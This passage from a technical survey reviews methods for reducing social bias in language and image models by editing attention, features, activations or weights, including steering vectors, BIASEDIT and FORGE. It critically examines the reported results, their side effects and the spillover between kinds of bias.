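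| Dataset | Model | Chosen β | Improvement in parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | 1.87% ± 0.86 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | 0.94% ± 0.68 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | 2.72% ± 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | 2.32% ± 0.77 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | 2.28% ± 0.17 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.60% ± 0.64 |

BERT always did best with flatter attention, while RoBERTa did best with sharper attention on two of the three datasets. Neither direction is fairer in every case, so an engineer would have to tune β for each model and task. The gains are also small, and the last is within one standard deviation of zero.

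Later methods are more selective. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, look for the layers where attention favors one of two people and scale attention only there. *AtPatch Debugging Transformers via Hot Fixing Over Attention* (2026) describes a method designed for models that attend too much to a protected attribute, which redistributes attention while the model runs.

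### Damping some features and boosting others

Sparse embedding modulation combines both kinds of reweighting in a single edit. The 2026 paper *SEM* applies it to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, which lets users search for photographs by typing a description. A search for "a photo of a criminal" may return photographs mostly of people of one gender or race.

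The method passes the vector for the search text through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It finds gender-related features by comparing each feature's activity on captions about men or women with its activity on 328 neutral captions. It then weakens the features with high bias scores and strengthens those that represent the content of the search. A simpler version in the paper only weakens features, multiplying each by (1 − S)², where S is its bias score, so a feature with a score of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its strength.

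The next table shows the results of searching CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with two sizes of CLIP. Gender skew measures how unbalanced the results are for stereotyped searches such as the one about criminals. Precision is the share of correct results in searches for a hair colour. Projection removes the whole gender subspace from the text vector without an autoencoder.

| CLIP version | Measure | No edit | Projection | Damping only | Damping and boosting |
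|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Gender skew | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.110 | 0.240 |
| ViT-B/16 | Precision | 0.629 | 0.659 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| ViT-L/14 | Gender skew | 0.237 | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.199 |
| ViT-L/14 | Precision | 0.622 | 0.692 | 0.545 | 0.699 |

On the smaller model, damping alone gave the most balanced results, and adding boosting improved precision but lost much of that gain in balance. On the larger model, damping alone was barely fairer than the full method and much less precise. On another task, telling land birds from water birds against misleading backgrounds, the smaller model's accuracy on its worst group was 8.1% with damping alone and 43.3% with boosting added. Damping can evidently remove features that are necessary for the task, and boosting partly makes up for the loss.

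In these searches, removal by projection left less gender skew than the full method on both models. But on two other versions of CLIP and a different set of faces, projecting out race raised the racial skew from 0.215 to 0.464 on one version and from 0.203 to 0.322 on the other, while damping and boosting lowered it to 0.171 and 0.152. As with KnowBias and CRISPR, the edits differ in what they change as well as how they change it, so the advantage of damping and boosting here could come from the autoencoder's features. Projecting out the same features that the full method damps would test this.

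### Steering toward less stereotyped answers

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, made a steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. For each kind, they took 300 BBQ questions and made two versions of each question, one with the letter of a more stereotyped answer attached and one with the letter of a less stereotyped answer. They then subtracted the activation at the last word of one version from the activation at the last word of the other. The vector is the main direction of these differences.

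This vector points from one kind of answer to another and doesn't represent gender or race, so adding it pushes every answer the same way, whichever groups the question mentions. Siddique and colleagues added the vectors in layer 13 or 14, where they had found that a linear classifier could start to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

| Kind of bias | BBQ accuracy, no edit | Instruction to be fair | Fine-tuning | Steering |
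|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.5% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 67.3% |
| Appearance | 51.8% | 61.8% | 51.2% | 62.3% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| Gender | 53.0% | 56.3% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| Nationality | 57.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| Race | 55.5% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Religion | 51.2% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 58.0% |
| Socioeconomic status | 55.3% | 63.8% | 59.0% | 65.3% |

Steering improved on the unedited model in all eight cases, by an average of 12.8 points. According to the paper's text, steering beat every other method on eight of nine kinds of bias, but the results cover only eight kinds, and steering was best on seven. Religion was the exception, and the religion vector also lowered the ICAT score on StereoSet from 87.6 to 83.5. The gender and race vectors raised their ICAT scores by 4.3 and 3.0 points.

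Accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.7% to 46.8%. The paper gives this as 3.9%, but that is the fall in percentage points, and the relative loss is 7.7%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about 15% of its advantage over guessing. The alternatives seemed to do much more harm, with accuracy falling to 27.3% after fine-tuning and to 34.4% with the instruction. Part of the drop with the instruction may reflect how the model phrased its answers, since one sentence about fairness is unlikely to erase a third of a model's knowledge.

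The BBQ gains have the same weakness as CRISPR's. In the paper's example, steering changes an answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer", and the less stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question will often be similar to "Can't answer". Siddique and colleagues don't separate ambiguous from clear questions. If the test set is half ambiguous, as BBQ is, a model that got all the ambiguous questions right would need only 39% of the clear ones to reach even the highest score, 69.3%, and guessing would get 33% of them. Accuracy also rose by an average of 8.3 points on CLEAR-Bias, a set of adversarial prompts, which suggests that the vectors do more than produce "can't answer", but the clear BBQ questions would be a more direct test.

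One way to limit side effects is to steer only when a relevant feature is active. *debiaSAE* (2024) describes several such rules for a model that handles images and text. The rules use 12 autoencoder features whose descriptions mention fairness, gender equity or similar ideas. As in KnowBias, the steering is meant to strengthen a concept of fairness instead of weakening a stereotype.

### Choosing the strength of an edit

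Unlike deletion, all the edits in this section have an adjustable strength, and the best value depends partly on the measure used to choose it. Siddique and colleagues tried strengths from −2 to 2. Averaged over the eight vectors, BBQ accuracy on validation questions peaked at 1.6, with a gain of 13.6% and a 3.8% drop on MMLU. Stronger steering lowered BBQ accuracy too, because a model needs to understand a question to answer it correctly. Choosing the strength with a measure of this kind therefore helps avoid excessive edits to some extent, though at the peak the model has already lost some general ability.

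Demographic parity, by contrast, can improve while a classifier gets worse at its task, as happened when Zayed and colleagues reduced β toward zero. Without the 3% limit on lost performance, a search for the fairest β could therefore have settled on a nearly useless classifier.

For KnowBias, Pan and colleagues varied λ on Llama-3.2-3B and measured ICAT on StereoSet's two-sentence items. A value of 2 worked best for gender, race and religion. Lower values had less effect, and higher ones didn't improve scores further and sometimes made them slightly worse. ICAT includes a check for nonsense, so some decline at high values is expected. Because these items are also part of the main results, the StereoSet gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new items. A good value for one model may also not suit another. Qwen's setting of 3.5 changes each neuron two and a half times as much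 as a setting of 2 does.

An edit has more chances to do damage in an image generator, because the model builds a picture from random noise in many steps, each starting from the result of the last. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds learned directions for gender or race only in the most influential layers, and only during part of the generation process. To find those layers, the researchers ran a generator on two prompts with the same starting noise, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much closer the first image came to the second. They found that a few layers had most of the influence.

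Chen and colleagues report that this makes the people generated from prompts about occupations more diverse in the image generators FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, while preserving image quality. They learn the directions with a penalty that separates gender or race from incidental differences between images. Without it, the difference between two images would also include changes in pose or background, and steering more strongly would amplify those too.

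## Rewriting weights, and the effect on groups that were not targeted

Deleting a head or doubling a neuron applies the same rule to every chosen component. A program can instead calculate new values for some of a model's weights, chosen to lower its bias score. Those weights also help predict text about other groups, so the edit can change those predictions unintentionally.

### Training small networks to edit a large one

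In *BIASEDIT* (2025), Xu, Xu and colleagues train small "editor" networks to rewrite a few weight matrices in a language model. An editor receives the gradient of a bias loss for a batch of StereoSet sentences and outputs a change to one matrix. Only the editors learn during training, which takes about five hours for gender on Mistral 7B. They minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

bias loss = KL(P(s) ‖ P(a)) + KL(P(a) ‖ P(s))

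retention loss = KL(P_before(m) ‖ P_after(m))

Here s, a and m are the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions of a StereoSet sentence, such as the versions containing "soft", "determined" and "fish". The bias loss is zero when the edited model assigns s and a the same probability. The retention loss is zero when m is as likely as it was before the edit. Neither loss stops the editor from making both sensible sentences, s and a, less likely, which would lower the language-modelling score.

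The table shows the stereotype score (SS, ideally 50) and the language-modelling score (LMS, ideally 100) before and after editing.

| Model | Bias | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | Gender | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
| GPT2-medium | Race | 61.6 → 56.3 | 92.3 → 87.2 |
| GPT2-medium | Religion | 62.6 → 53.6 | 90.5 → 88.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Gender | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Race | 64.2 → 55.9 | 94.3 → 89.9 |
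| Gemma-2B | Religion | 62.4 → 47.4 | 93.4 → 88.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Race | 65.0 → 51.5 | 89.8 → 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Religion | 56.1 → 50.4 | 88.9 → 88.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race | 65.0 → 53.5 | 92.5 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Religion | 60.9 → 51.1 | 91.3 → 81.3 |

Xu and colleagues report "little to no impact" on language modelling, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama results. On gender, Llama lost 29% of its advantage over guessing, yet its combined ICAT score rose from 53 to 81 because the stereotype score improved so much. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. Every other change on the three general benchmarks was under two points.

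Training GPT2-medium without the retention loss produced another model that appeared fair because it could no longer model language properly. Its stereotype score for gender was 52.6, close to ideal, but its language-modelling score was 41.0, worse than guessing.

The stereotype scores probably overstate how well the edit would work on new text. At test time, the editors compute a separate update for each batch of test sentences, and Xu and colleagues average the scores over the batches. Each edited model therefore seems to be scored on the same sentences used to edit it. Xu and colleagues also report the best result among several choices of layers.

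They tested whether the edits generalise by replacing words like "soft" with synonyms. The stereotype score moved closer to 50 in eight of twelve cases, but on Mistral it moved away from 50 for gender (48.2 to 58.2) and religion (53.5 to 58.2). Three of the eight improvements are doubtful because the edited Llama's scores on the synonyms match its scores on the original sentences to within 0.01, which may be a copying error. Many models also showed little bias on the synonyms before editing. For example, the unedited Llama's gender score was 45.4 on the synonyms, compared with 72.3 on the original words.

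### Which layers tolerate editing

To find where GPT2-medium stores bias, Xu and colleagues added noise to the word that names the group, then restored the model's internal values one at a time. Restoring the early feed-forward blocks did the most to bring back the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

But changing the first three layers damaged language modelling much more than changing the last three, especially in Mistral and Llama. Xu and colleagues suggest that early layers handle basic word patterns that later layers depend on, so errors in the early layers spread and grow. They therefore edited only the last two or three layers, or the second-to-last one in Gemma.

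### Repairing one toxic sentence at a time

FORGE, the weight-editing method from Hsu and colleagues, starts from a sentence that the model has completed badly:

1. Generate a continuation and find the first point where a classifier rates its toxicity above 0.1.
2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn to see which one contributes most to the toxicity.
3. Try the model's 30 most likely tokens at that position, and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
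4. Change the weights so that the best acceptable token becomes more likely than the toxic ones.
5. Generate the whole continuation again. Keep the change if toxicity has risen by no more than 0.02, and otherwise undo it.

FORGE has two versions of step 4. The low-rank version edits the final matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If h is the activation at the chosen position, a token's score is its row times h. The new weights have to satisfy

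(W_safe − W_toxic) · h ≥ 0.1

For example, if the toxic token scores 5.0 and the safe one 4.6, the edit must shift the difference by at least 0.5. Similar constraints protect earlier repairs and the model's preferred words on neutral prompts. The program finds the smallest change that meets all the constraints. "Low-rank" means the change has the form UA, where U holds four fixed patterns across the vocabulary and A sets how they combine. For GPT-2, this leaves 3,072 numbers to choose instead of 38.6 million.

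The null-space version edits feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers. It restricts the change to directions that neutral text hardly uses, so ordinary predictions should stay about the same. It offers no exact guarantee for individual words.

The check in step 5 covers only the prompt under repair, and FORGE can make up to 15 repairs per prompt, so toxicity could in principle rise by 0.02 each time. The check also doesn't compare groups or measure fluency, so a harmless string of nonsense would pass. In the low-rank version's run on GPT-2, only 9 of the 42 training prompts needed repair, and the check rejected one of 17 proposed edits, so it contributed little to the good results.

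### FORGE and Attention Pruning on GPT-2

Hsu and colleagues compared FORGE with Attention Pruning, which searches for attention heads to delete, using the same toxicity-based bias score. That score falls when all text becomes less toxic, so the table also shows the score divided by average toxicity.

| Method | Bias | Average toxicity | Bias ÷ toxicity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
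| No edit | 0.462 | 0.139 | 3.3 | – |
| Attention Pruning | 0.120 | 0.047 | 2.6 | +19.2% |
| FORGE, low-rank | 0.128 | 0.040 | 3.2 | +7.4% |
| FORGE, null-space | 0.027 | 0.012 | 2.3 | +3.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.036 | 0.028 | 1.3 | +407.2% |

FORGE's null-space version gave its best result, a 94.1% reduction in bias with a 3.1% rise in perplexity. The low-rank version reduced bias by 72.3%, slightly less than Attention Pruning's 73.9%, but with a smaller loss of fluency. The low-rank version hardly changed the ratio of disparity to toxicity on GPT-2 and increased it on three of the four other models, while the null-space version reduced the ratio on all five. However, a low ratio doesn't show that a model is undamaged, since the fine-tuned model has the lowest ratio and the highest perplexity.

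The test seems fair, because both methods start from the same baseline and use the same measures. It's unclear whether Attention Pruning was tuned fairly, because Hsu and colleagues don't report how many heads they deleted, which prompts guided the search or how they balanced bias against perplexity. They defend their tuning only for the fine-tuning baselines. Still, there is no obvious sign that they handicapped Attention Pruning, since Dasu and colleagues themselves reported only a 37% reduction in bias on GPT-2 for about the same rise in perplexity. The comparison covers only one small model. FORGE's repairs also use the same kind of toxicity score later used to evaluate them, so some of its gains could come from exploiting the classifier's errors.

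FORGE appears to need much less data. It used 42 prompts, whereas Attention Pruning measured tens of thousands of sets of heads. FORGE's edits also carried over to 1,886 new prompts. Only nine prompts needed repair in the low-rank run, so this carryover probably reflects a broad shift toward milder words more than a series of local repairs.

The best version depends on the model. The null-space version reduced bias more on Llama-3.2-1B (99.5% against 80.0%), while the low-rank version reduced it more on Qwen2.5-3B (87.9% against 77.8%). When Hsu and colleagues switched off feed-forward blocks one at a time, toxicity depended most on a layer two thirds of the way through Llama, but on layers near the output in Qwen. This is consistent with where each version makes its edits, though they checked only these two models.

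The editing may also cause damage that the small rise in perplexity doesn't reflect. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) re-examined the editor that the null-space version is based on. It confirmed the main results for edited facts, but the fluency of generated text was 8 to 15% lower than the original paper had reported. Hsu and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text written by people, which wouldn't reveal a drop in the fluency of the model's own text. They also tested only prompts about gender and sex, so FORGE's effect on bias about race or religion is unknown.

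### Factual edits can introduce bias

Changing weights can affect demographic groups even if the edit is unrelated to fairness. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues changed facts about individual people in five models. Their dataset, SEESAW-CF, has 3,516 edits to a person's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language.

One edit makes the model give Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language as English instead of Dutch. The researchers then ask for the native language of English speakers, such as Barack Obama, and check whether the model still prefers "English" to "Dutch" as strongly as before. They compare the average change for people of different races, regions and genders.

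After an editor network called MEND changed one person's citizenship in GPT-J, the model's confidence in the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from African and Asian countries fell. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. Halevy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained more about North Americans, which made the model's knowledge of them more robust.

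But the harm didn't always fall on these groups. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, reduced confidence mostly about people from North America and Europe. With MEMIT, a method that spreads a change over several layers, Llama 2 and both Mistral models lost more confidence about men than about women. The results are stronger evidence of uneven side effects than of a consistent bias against particular groups.

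Edits also changed other facts about the same person. GPT-J's accuracy on a person's field of work fell from 24% to 7% after MEMIT changed their gender, and to 2% after MEND did. After an edit, one description of a physicist began, "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat". In a sample of 252 pairs of descriptions, three annotators found significantly more sexism after MEMIT changed someone's gender, usually from male to female, and more xenophobia after it changed their citizenship.

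A newer study supports the general finding about side effects but isn't a replication, because it doesn't compare demographic groups. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten factual edits to Llama-3-8B with ROME, which changes a single weight matrix. One language model proposed differences between the original and edited models' answers, and another tested each one by trying to use it to tell which model had written new answers.

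On prompts from BOLD, a dataset designed to reveal stereotypes, an average of 37 of the 50 proposed differences passed this test. The edited model often started writing about politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned places like Tirana. It described entertainers as political figures and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change, so a short multiple-choice benchmark could easily miss side effects like these.

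### When reducing one bias makes another worse

Spillover is a change in bias about one group caused by an edit aimed at another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran the broadest test of it in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four on StereoSet, for a total of 640 evaluations.

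Two of the techniques, labeled logit steering and activation patching, project out a bias direction. Logit steering does this in one layer, and activation patching does it in the last five. The other techniques are BiasEdit and an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the ICAT score for the targeted bias. The score was significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations of other kinds of bias. These percentages don't measure how often an edit that improved the score for the targeted bias lowered the score for another kind. Chand and colleagues address that only with a scatter plot, in which many edits that reduced the targeted stereotypes increased others.

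In the clearest example, targeting race lowered the ICAT score for profession by an average of 3.20 points and the score for race by 1.70. The test implies a 95% interval of about −6.0 to −0.4 for the change in the profession score. This is fairly weak evidence, because about one of the 16 combinations of target and outcome tested would pass by chance. The fall in ICAT could also reflect lost coherence rather than stronger stereotypes about professions.

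Chand and colleagues attribute the effects on untargeted groups to entangled representations. Text about religion, for example, often also concerns ethnicity, gender roles and jobs, so a model may store these subjects in overlapping directions, and changing one disturbs the others. Religion showed the largest spillovers, both good and bad. But it had only 78 test items, which gives a stereotype score a margin of error of about 11 points, so noise could explain much of the spillover.

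General damage to the models would also explain the results. Targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points, and targeting race lowered it by almost exactly as much. If the edits simply made the models worse at language, the drops should be similar whatever the target. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models tended to lose more. Projecting out random directions would help distinguish damage from entanglement, but Chand and colleagues didn't include that control.

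Most of the techniques also worked poorly on their own targets. The targeted stereotype score fell in 72.5% of runs with BiasEdit, 45.0% with the instruction, 42.5% with activation patching and 35.0% with logit steering. Edits that moved scores at random would lower them about half the time. The study is therefore good evidence that weak or damaging edits have side effects, but much weaker evidence about edits that work. BiasEdit worked most often but had the widest range of results. One of its three most beneficial spillovers came with a fall of more than 20% in the language-modelling score.

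### When reducing one bias reduces others

Other studies have found the opposite kind of spillover. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, edited Llama-2-7B with StereoSet sentences about one kind of bias and tested it on all four kinds. They used only pairs where the model originally preferred the stereotype. The table shows the percentage of pairs where that preference reversed.

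| Method | Edited on | Race | Gender | Religion | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Race | 45.8% | 33.6% | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| ROME | Religion | 35.4% | 33.6% | 36.4% | 38.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Race | 24.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Religion | 2.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% | 1.9% |

Yan and colleagues see this as evidence that debiasing generalises. But the model initially preferred the stereotyped option in every pair, so any reversal would be in the desired direction, and a model choosing at random would reverse half of the preferences. With ROME, editing religious stereotypes reversed more preferences about professions than about religion, which looks more like a general disturbance to the model than a learned change in how it treats stereotypes.

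ROME also seriously damaged the model when Yan and colleagues applied all 929 edits. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense, fell from 69.1% to 50.1%, the level of guessing. Constrained fine-tuning kept accuracy at 68.6% and had much less effect on other kinds of bias than ROME did.

Even a single edit often failed to change the underlying stereotype. ROME made the chosen unbiased sentence more likely than the biased one 95.8% of the time, but a paraphrase of the unbiased sentence was more likely than the biased sentence and all its paraphrases only 5.0% of the time.

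The carry-over from race to gender that Pan and colleagues found is stronger evidence, because their edit did not make the model's reasoning collapse. In one test, three questions about race and problem-solving were enough to find neurons whose editing also reduced other stereotypes. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to counteract gender bias reduced every other kind of bias tested. This involved retraining rather than editing selected components, but it also suggests that a model can learn something about bias that applies to several groups.

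In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), debiasing small BERT-type models only for gender and race also improved scores for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. The overall CrowS-Pairs score of one of the models, TinyBERT, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, so it then preferred the anti-stereotype slightly more often than the stereotype.

If two stereotypes depend on the same weights, an edit aimed at one could weaken both, or weaken that one while strengthening the other. The methods with the best evidence of beneficial spillover try to strengthen a general ability to recognise or counteract bias, while Chand and colleagues' projections remove a direction specific to one attribute. That difference might explain the conflicting results, but the studies also used different models and benchmarks. A fairer test would run both kinds of edit on the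 same model, at strengths that reduce the targeted bias equally.
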